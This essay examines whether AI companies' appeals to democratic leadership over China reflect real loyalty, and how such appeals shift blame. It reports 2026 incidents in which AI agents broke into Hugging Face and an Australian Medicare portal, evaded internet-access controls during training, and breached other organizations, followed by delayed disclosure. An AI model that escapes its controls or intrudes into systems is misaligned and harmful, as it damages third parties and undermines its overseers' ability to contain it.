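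Someone who says that authoritarian rule is nearly as bad as extinction should be able to explain why democracies trade and ally with authoritarian states. The best answer is that only worldwide and permanent authoritarian rule is that bad. That answer is reasonable, but it means that the speaker can't rely on China's present conduct alone and also has to show that a Chinese lead in AI would probably make such rule worldwide and permanent.

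### Objections to deciding by expected loss

Goodin's objection applies to the whole calculation. The chances are guesses, and a formula can make them look like measurements. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Anyone who wants to justify racing can choose numbers that support it. But a government that refuses to estimate the chances must still choose a policy, and its choice will implicitly favor some estimates over others. Writing the estimates down at least lets other people challenge them.

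Kavka proposed a different rule in *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980). When two disasters are of roughly the same order and nobody can say precisely how bad or how likely each is, he thought it rational to choose the policy with the smallest chance of any disaster. In the first example, holding back carries a 25% chance of one disaster or the other and racing carries 20%, so his rule favors racing. If racing raised the chance of catastrophe to 20%, the total chance of disaster from racing would be 30%, and the rule would favor holding back. But the rule treats the two disasters as roughly equally bad, and Hook and Russell disagreed about whether they are.

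Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought the lives lost in a nuclear war and the freedom lost under Soviet rule were different kinds of harm with no common scale, so that it made no sense to call one half as bad as the other. People do weigh freedom against life, as when a dissident accepts a risk of execution. But her choice shows only how much freedom is worth to her, and gives her no authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept for it. The break-even rule has the same limitation, because it adds up losses regardless of who bears them or who agreed to the risk.

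The calculation also ignores the difference between harming people and failing to help them, which matters here as much as it does for national partiality. If an American company lost control of its AI, Americans would have caused the disaster, but if China came to dominate the world, they would only have failed to prevent it. Hook's side can appeal to Augustine, who, as Bellamy reports, thought that failing to protect the innocent from a grave injustice was as much a crime as committing it. But Augustine had in mind people who were able to give protection, and a race might not provide any. Someone who is unpersuaded by Augustine and counts harm he causes twice as heavily as harm he allows should double the threshold in the first example. Racing would then be worth the risk only if life under lasting authoritarian rule were worse than human extinction.

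## Do the developers act on the loyalty they claim?

A democratic lead in AI could be worth its risks even if the companies building the technology cared only about profit. But anyone who accepts those risks for democracy's sake is trusting the companies to act on the loyalty they claim even when that is inconvenient, and their record gives some evidence of whether they will.

A company that is loyal to democracy should sometimes put democracy's interests ahead of its own, at some loss to itself. It should also let voters, legislatures and courts overrule it. A company's conduct can show which considerations tend to prevail in its decisions, but not what any executive privately feels, because a company has many people with many motives.

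### Customers and chips in China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. It had already been refusing customers inside those regions, as had OpenAI. Chhabra told senators that no other leading developer had gone this far, and that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first".

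In a statement Anthropic published the next month, Amodei wrote that the company was "forgoing significant short-term revenue". An executive told the Financial Times that the loss would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would be about 3%. That is a real cost, but easy to bear for a company whose revenue had grown sevenfold in nine months. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially, because some Chinese customers were potential competitors who could have trained their own models on Claude's answers.

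Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, draws the opposite conclusion from the same loyalty. He argues that selling chips to China keeps the world's developers dependent on American technology, because Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's and write their software for them. This could be true, at least for older chips. But Huang's view of the national interest is also very good for Nvidia, which estimated in May 2025 that restrictions on a single chip, the H20, would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. The company obeyed the restrictions because the law required it to.

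Anthropic's support for chip controls deserves the same suspicion. Anthropic buys chips and does not sell them, so the controls cost it nothing directly and slow some of its competitors. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of loyalty because the ban cost Anthropic revenue.

### Money from the Gulf

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf have a lot of money and energy, and AI companies need both. Hereditary rulers hold power in all of these countries, so a company that says democracies must lead has reason to hesitate before relying on them.

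In 2024 Anthropic turned away Saudi investors, reportedly on national security grounds. But in July 2025 Wired published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he thought Anthropic would struggle to stay among the leading developers without the money. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's next funding round, and MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, helped to lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

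Amodei distinguished between taking a Gulf state's money and building data centers on its territory. An investor with a small stake has little control over the models, while a government that hosts a large data center could seize the chips or threaten to. The distinction is sound, but he conceded that investors gain some soft power, because a company that wants more money later will be reluctant to offend them.

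In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42. The project is part of a program OpenAI started to spread "democratic AI". Musk's xAI later announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with a company backed by the Saudi state.

The defense of these deals with Gulf states is that the American government supported them and that a state running on American chips and models is less likely to depend on Huawei. Someone loyal to the United States as a country can reasonably accept that argument, but it is harder to accept out of loyalty to democracy as a political system, because the deals strengthen governments that their citizens can't vote out.

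### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In most of these cases, the loyal choice was also profitable, or the sacrifice was small. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is more informative because the company had a lot to lose by refusing.

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop AI for national security. According to DW, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following chronology from a court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth directed the department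 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". This allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days.

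Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. DW reports that she thought the government was free to stop using Claude but seemed to be punishing the company for criticizing it. In August the court ruled for Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it found the designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional act of retaliation.
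- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld therefore still stands.

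The government's argument has some merit. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) gives two examples from the government's evidence. Researchers at one agency could not get Claude to answer their questions, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court's majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require the government to show that Anthropic acted with malice.

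Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their objection that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination: "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext".

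The refusal was expensive. The agreement was worth only about $100 million a year, but the label could drive away any company that does business with the Pentagon. Anthropic also benefited, since many people admired the refusal and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps that weekend. Anthropic probably could not have counted on that.

On balance, the refusal is evidence of loyalty to democratic values, and it shows that this loyalty can conflict with obedience to a democratic government. Amodei, unlike the president Hegseth serves, was not elected, and a company that decides which lawful operations an army may carry out takes over a choice that voters normally delegate to their government. But no law required Anthropic to sell its product on the government's terms, and it took its case to the courts, which is how a democracy settles such disputes. Its limits also protected Americans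 from a power that Amodei thinks could end democratic government. The ban on mass surveillance covers only Americans, so it is weaker evidence of concern for everyone else.

Other companies resisted less. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic refused, and Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In February 2025, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In the post announcing the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", using that claim to justify removing a limit on Google's own conduct.

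### When Anthropic would pause

On the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic replaced a promise that had made it unusual among AI companies. In 2023 it had promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the promise conditional on what competitors do.

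The new commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at its 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

1. Anthropic is ahead. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
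2. All competitors are careful. It has strong evidence that everyone who has or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments for safety. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the most worrying situation, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. It says only that it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost.

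Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused development to work on safety while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also says the rewrite had been in preparation for about a year, so the Pentagon's ultimatum did not cause it.

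The collective-action argument has some force, because one company's pause gives the world very little extra time if several companies are nearly level. The promise to match careful competitors is also a sensible way to build trust, since it rewards them for being careful.

But the argument has little to do with democracy. Under these commitments, a competitor a month behind with weaker safeguards would release Anthropic from its promise to delay, whether that competitor was OpenAI or a Chinese company. The policy protects Anthropic's place among the leading developers. Anthropic believes this is good for the world, and it may be right, but democracies would keep their lead if Anthropic paused and OpenAI did not.

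The condition may also never apply. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes an AI frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. While they stay close, neither is likely to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, and the July 2026 version still contains the appendix on competitors.

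### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic explained why a company could not be expected to stop alone, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training evaded the controls on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters and the Associated Press.

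Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. It later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses count against the most cynical view of the companies. Neither company waited for its rivals or China to stop first, and holding back a finished model costs money. The pauses also show that a company can sometimes pause despite competition.

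The pauses are weaker evidence of loyalty to anything beyond the company. Both companies had just learned that their systems could attack strangers. Such attacks could lead to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so a purely selfish company would probably have paused too. The pauses that had a fixed length lasted weeks, while Anthropic estimated the American lead over China at several months or more, so neither company had to choose between safety and keeping that lead.

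### A slowdown the size of the lead

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the rate at which their models improve, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

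He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts such agreements.
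3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Competition with China limits how far the plan can go. According to Bauschard, Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Kumari reports that Amodei expects chip controls and better security to widen that lead over the next three to five years. He thinks narrow agreements with China are possible, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, joint tests for acute risks or perhaps limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A broad agreement to slow down would be much harder because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

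Amodei's rule improves on his earlier essays, which put no figure on how much of their lead democracies should use for safety. But it limits only how much they may slow down, not how much risk they may take. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while the lead may be only several months. The measures that would lengthen it take years, and the danger he describes could arrive within one year. If the lead is short, his rule allows less time for safety work than he says is needed.

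Bauschard also sees a tension between Amodei's worry that AI may escape human control and his scenario in which AI systems obediently help the Chinese military dominate democracies. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", but his essay was prompted largely by an American company's failure to prevent one of them.

The plan also suits Anthropic's business. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leading companies all slow down together, they stay in the lead. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public, though he took Amodei's worries at face value. The commitment to embedded evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the rest of the plan, because outsiders with that much access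 may find and report things that embarrass the company.

Other people wanted a slowdown before Amodei did. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They would probably earn less if AI development slowed, and signing could hurt their careers, so the letter is fairly strong evidence that many people inside the industry mean what they say.

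The responses to the essay divided roughly by position:

- Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Alberto reports that Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal too.
- Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself.
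- President Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).
- The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that it was full of measures for containing China.

A slowdown that froze the order of the companies would hurt Zuckerberg's company the most, because it is behind the leaders, and Altman's the least, because it is near the front. Both men may believe what they say, but one could have predicted their answers from their companies' positions without knowing their loyalties.

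### What voters want

Trump's answer makes the standard of democratic control hard to apply. If loyalty to democracy means following the elected president, American developers should go as fast as they can. But a president is only one part of a democracy, and polls suggest that most Americans do not share his view on this question.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults. Given a choice, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The result deserves extra weight because the Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, favors an American lead.

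That choice did not mention China, but a 2024 YouGov survey of 1,040 Americans did. The survey, reported by Time magazine, was for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. About half of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building very powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. In another question, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it very easy to choose.

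Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in 2025 and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI well. The median shares across countries were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This supports the claim that people outside the United States prefer American rules to Chinese ones, but it is hardly a mandate for American companies.

Polls like these measure opinions that many people formed on the spot, and "more slowly" is easy to choose when nobody says what it would mean for jobs or defense. Votes in Congress are better evidence of what a democracy has decided. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Whatever voters think about pace, their senators did not want states to lose the power to regulate AI.

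### Companies and binding law

The American government has asked little of AI developers, so their obedience to its rules is weak evidence of loyalty. A better test is whether they want lawmakers to have the power to overrule them.

California has the longest record. In 2024 its legislature passed the safety-testing bill SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. European governments went further in their AI Act and offered companies a code of practice to help them comply.

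| Company | Support for binding rules | Resistance to binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed SB 53, opposed the ban on state laws, signed the European code, gave $20 million to a political group that favors AI regulation | Asked California to narrow SB 1047 before giving it cautious support |
| OpenAI | Signed the European code, called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 | Opposed SB 1047; its president helped to fund a political committee that fights state AI laws |
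| Google | Signed the European code | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Little public support | Opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code, funded its own committee for state elections |
| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047; xAI signed the code's chapter on safety | Declined to sign the rest of the code |

A company can support regulation for selfish reasons, since rules that a rich developer can easily afford may burden its smaller competitors. The evidence that Anthropic had this motive is weak, because SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption.

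SB 53 also provides much less than democratic control. It requires companies to explain their precautions but does not let the state stop a model. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that under the federal government's voluntary testing, the company "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems. He meant this as reassurance that testing did not slow the company down. By June 2026, when Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Anthropic was asking lawmakers to take away some of that autonomy.

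On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed something weaker, a voluntary agreement that the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

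Outside audits could still do some good, particularly if the auditors publish what they find. But Congress did not vote on the accord, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. A developer could have reason to sign because it welcomes democratic control or because it hopes to avoid a law, so its signature is almost no evidence of its motive.

### Why profitable loyalty proves so little

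Conduct is evidence of a motive only if people with that motive are more likely to behave that way than people without it. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be loyal to democracy or selfish. If nine in ten companies of either kind would support chip controls that hurt Chinese competitors, its support for them shouldn't change your odds. If half of the loyal companies but only one in ten selfish ones would refuse the Pentagon's ultimatum, its refusal should raise the odds that it is loyal to five to one.

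These numbers are invented, and the second pair is open to dispute. A selfish company might refuse in order to keep its engineers or please its customers. If a quarter of selfish companies would do so, the odds rise only to two to one. But the method explains why most of the conduct companies cite on their own behalf should not persuade anyone. Likewise, taking a profitable course does not show that a company is disloyal, since a loyal one would often do the same.

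By this standard, the record supports a different judgment of each company:

- **Anthropic** has the best evidence of loyalty, mainly its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the revenue it gave up from Chinese-owned customers. Its acceptance of Gulf money and the change to its scaling policy point the other way. Both protected its ability to keep building the most capable models.
- **OpenAI** made the most extensive pauses, but after the most serious incident. Its data centers in Abu Dhabi sit badly with its talk of democratic AI, and its support for mandatory rules is too recent to weigh much.
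- **Google** gave up a limit on military work in the name of democracy and has taken no comparable loss for it.
- **Meta** has mostly resisted binding rules. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's stated belief that spreading AI widely is safer, and equally consistent with the interests of a company trying to catch up.
- **xAI** has done too little in either direction to judge.
- **Nvidia** has followed the law on chips while arguing for the version of the national interest that sells the most of them.

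Anthropic's conduct suggests that its loyalty to democracy is real but limited. It has given up customers, contracts and some control over its own affairs, but not its place at the frontier. Amodei would say this is consistent, because a careful company can help democracy only if it is among the leaders. He may be right, but by that reasoning loyalty never requires the company to make the sacrifice it would find hardest.

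A democratic lead does not require any particular company to lead. An American developer that cared only about the democratic lead could stop building more capable models when a more careful American developer was ahead, and lend that developer its chips and researchers. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and start assisting it. So far, OpenAI and its American rivals have all kept competing.

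## How the appeal moves blame away from the developer

If a system built by a leading American developer caused a disaster, the developer's claim to be working for democracy would affect whom the public blamed and whether the system's builders blamed themselves.

### From "we chose to build" to "democracies must lead"

Suppose a developer said plainly, "We are building something that could kill a great many people, because we expect it to make money and do good." Five changes can turn this into a statement about China in which the company hardly appears. I know of no company that has made all five, and each change may be accurate in a given case.

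The developer can begin by presenting its work as a benefit to the nation rather than to itself. OpenAI's program OpenAI for Countries sets up projects with foreign governments. A briefing by the Australian Department of Finance lists the program's first principle as "Extend and maintain US technology leadership". The projects would also bring OpenAI business, but the principle mentions only the gain to the United States.

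The appeal also presents a nation or group of nations, rather than the developer, as the one acting. In December 2026 Jensen Huang told American lawmakers that "America must win the global AI competition", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. In Anthropic's version, democracies must lead. But companies, not nations, choose to train these models, and the word "must" makes that choice look forced by circumstances.

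The appeal also presents the rival as the source of the danger. Anthropic calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition". In a speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025) treats his warning as part of a wider story in which the good guys must win. Both warnings could be right and still draw attention away from what the developer is building. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council in October that the United States might be "racing to build" its own adversary (RTTNews, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026).

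Next, the state's approval replaces permission from the people exposed to the risk. Anthropic writes that responsibility for the rules of AI "should rest with democratically elected governments", which is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies should write the rules. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a June hearing at which American lawmakers of both parties again backed a US lead in AI, but they can give permission only for Americans.

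Finally, the appeal makes anyone who criticizes the company appear to oppose the country. President Trump's charge of a "SICK conspiracy" to slow AI portrayed critics this way. Blaszczyk notes that AI companies routinely cite competition with China when they lobby for less oversight, which puts legislators who want safety rules under suspicion of helping Beijing.

After all five changes, the developer's statement no longer mentions that a company chose to build anything. It reads, "Democracies must stay ahead of China, our elected leaders agree, and people who object are helping Beijing."

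### What happens to the sense of responsibility

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who have moral standards avoid reproaching themselves when they violate them. He called this moral disengagement. In "Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities" (1999) he described eight ways of doing it, and three of them match the changes above:

- Moral justification: a person presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose, so that he can approve of himself for it.
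- Displacement of responsibility: he sees himself as carrying out what an authority wants.
- Diffusion of responsibility: many people contribute to the harm, so each of them feels that he did little.

Moral justification resembles the appeal to higher loyalties but does not require a dilemma. Bandura thought it especially powerful because it can turn a harmful act into a source of pride. On this account, an engineer who feels torn when she joins an AI company might feel patriotic about the same work a few years later.

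Experiments suggest that sharing or handing over responsibility makes people harsher. In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were not real. Some students each chose one person's shocks alone. Others worked in teams of three, and the victim supposedly received the average of their choices. The students in teams chose stronger shocks, although each student's choice still counted for a third of the average.

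In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 participants followed the experimenter's instructions up to the highest shock, 450 volts. When another person pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Jerry Burger partly repeated the study decades later. He and two colleagues found that participants who spoke of feeling responsible were more likely to stop, and that none continued after being told they had no other choice. People seem to go along more readily when they believe in the purpose than when they are simply ordered to, which suggests that appealing to a cause such as democracy may work better than giving a command.

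These were short laboratory experiments with strangers, whereas AI executives make decisions over years, with lawyers and critics watching. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly correlational. A 2014 review by Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel combined studies of more than 17,000 children and teenagers and found a correlation of about 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This correlation is modest, and it may arise because aggressive children make more excuses. The research makes it plausible that the appeal weakens developers' sense of responsibility, but nobody has shown that it does.

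Onlookers can be misled too. Neeru Paharia and colleagues found in 2009 that people judged a drug company less harshly when it sold a medicine to another firm that raised the price than when it raised the price itself. This leniency disappeared when people compared the two cases side by side.

### The appeal works only if it is true

Feeling less responsible does not make a person less responsible. Whether the appeal really moves blame away from the developer depends on what kind of defense it is. In his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses", the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. When we justify an act, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad", whereas when we excuse it, we admit that it was bad but deny that we were fully responsible.

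When a developer says that democracies must lead AI development, "must" can mean that the developer has a duty to act or that it has no choice. The appeal moves blame most easily when nobody asks which is meant. A developer that means a duty is claiming to have done right, so it cannot also say that someone else made the decision. A claim to have had no choice is hard to believe from companies that have since paused some of their most important work without being forced to.

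The appeal's best defenders intend it as a justification, and for that it has to be true. A firefighter may break down a door because there is a child inside. If the house was empty, he was not justified, though he has a good excuse if he had reason to believe a child was there. His excuse is much weaker if a neighbor told him the house was empty and he didn't listen. Similarly, a developer that was wrong about China could plead an honest mistake only if it had made some effort to find out.

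The justification also covers only what the purpose requires. The firefighter may not take the jewelry or smash the windows next door. If a lead over China justifies training a dangerous model, it does not justify poor security, skipping a week-long test or hiding an accident, unless these things were also necessary for the lead. The justification therefore does not cover most of the harm that a careless developer might do.

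### What a justified risk-taker still owes

In 1905 a captain kept his ship tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, because a storm made it too dangerous to leave. Waves drove the ship against the dock and damaged the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the state's supreme court found that the captain had acted prudently, but it still made the ship's owner pay the dock's owners $500 because he had protected the ship at their expense.

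A developer that really was justified in taking a risk for democracy would have similar debts:

- **The least dangerous means.** It should use the safest method that still achieves the purpose, and pay for that method itself.
- **Disclosure.** It should tell people about the risk beforehand where it can, and tell them quickly when something goes wrong, so that they can protect themselves.
- **Repair.** It should compensate those it harms, including foreigners, without waiting for a court to order it.
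- **Stopping.** It should stop when the reason for the risk lapses.

No company can pay the third debt after human extinction, and money would be a poor substitute for millions of lives. The greater the possible harm, the more the developer has to rely on the other three debts.

### Many hands

It is hard to assign blame when many people contribute to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands." In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980), he criticized two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores the people below who knew what they were doing, and blaming the whole group treats those who caused the harm like those who tried to prevent it.

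Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by what he contributed to the outcome and by whether he acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He did not accept that someone is cleared because another person would have done the same thing in his place. Applied to organizations as well as individuals, his approach gives roughly this division for a catastrophe caused by an American company's AI:

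| Party | What it controls | What it answers for | What it can fairly plead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to build, how fast, with what tests | Its choice to build and its own accidents | A careless rival left it fewer safe options |
| State | Laws, inspections, treaties | Dangers that it knew of and left unregulated | The companies knew more than it did |
| Investors and suppliers | Money, chips and the terms attached | Any pressure that they put on the developer to hurry | They do not run the tests |
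| Rival | Its own AI projects | Its own accidents, and its part in a race if it joined one | It was responding to the other side |

Shares of blame do not have to add up to a fixed total. If two people push a boulder onto a house, each is fully responsible for the damage. China could be fully to blame for a reckless program of its own without making an American company that let its model escape any less to blame.

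Thompson's approach also applies inside the company. An engineer who raised the alarm is less to blame than the manager who ignored her, even though both worked on the model.

### The Medicare portal

An accident in 2026 shows how this works when the people harmed live in a democracy. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had assigned the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, but OpenAI's review found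 no evidence that it reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by August 12. They told the Australians 29 days later, in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the government was formally told.

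Australian politicians mostly blamed the company. AP's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. But AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that he also called the company "constructive and open" the following week, and that the government had still not worked out who was legally responsible. HeadTopics reports that police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

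Many news reports called the agent "rogue", which makes the software sound like the culprit. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, rejected that view. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when asked why the company had not called ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation", but that this was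 "not good enough". In Austin's terms these are fairly modest excuses, because Kwon admitted the company had done wrong.

Some of his other remarks spread responsibility more widely. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites and said others might do on purpose what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. Both points are sensible, but the first is about what the victims should do and the second is about worse actors. The article does not mention any appeal to China or to the AI race.

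I doubt that such an appeal could have answered the Australians. Australia is a democracy and an American ally, and OpenAI had invited it to join what the Department of Finance briefing calls a coalition for "US-built democratic AI". The company could not tell Australians that their loss was necessary to protect democracies, because Australia was one of the democracies it claimed to protect. An appeal to American interests alone would have given Australians no reason to accept the harm.

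Competing with China for the lead in AI did not require an agent to get into a Medicare server while it researched health spending. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet, and that this had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The new monitoring evidently does not prevent every breach, but it shows that a safer method was available.

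The delay is even harder to defend in the name of democracy, because keeping quiet protected no democracy. For 83 days after the breach, the Australians did not know about a hole in a government server that any other hacker, including one working for an authoritarian state, could have found. OpenAI had done something similar before. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

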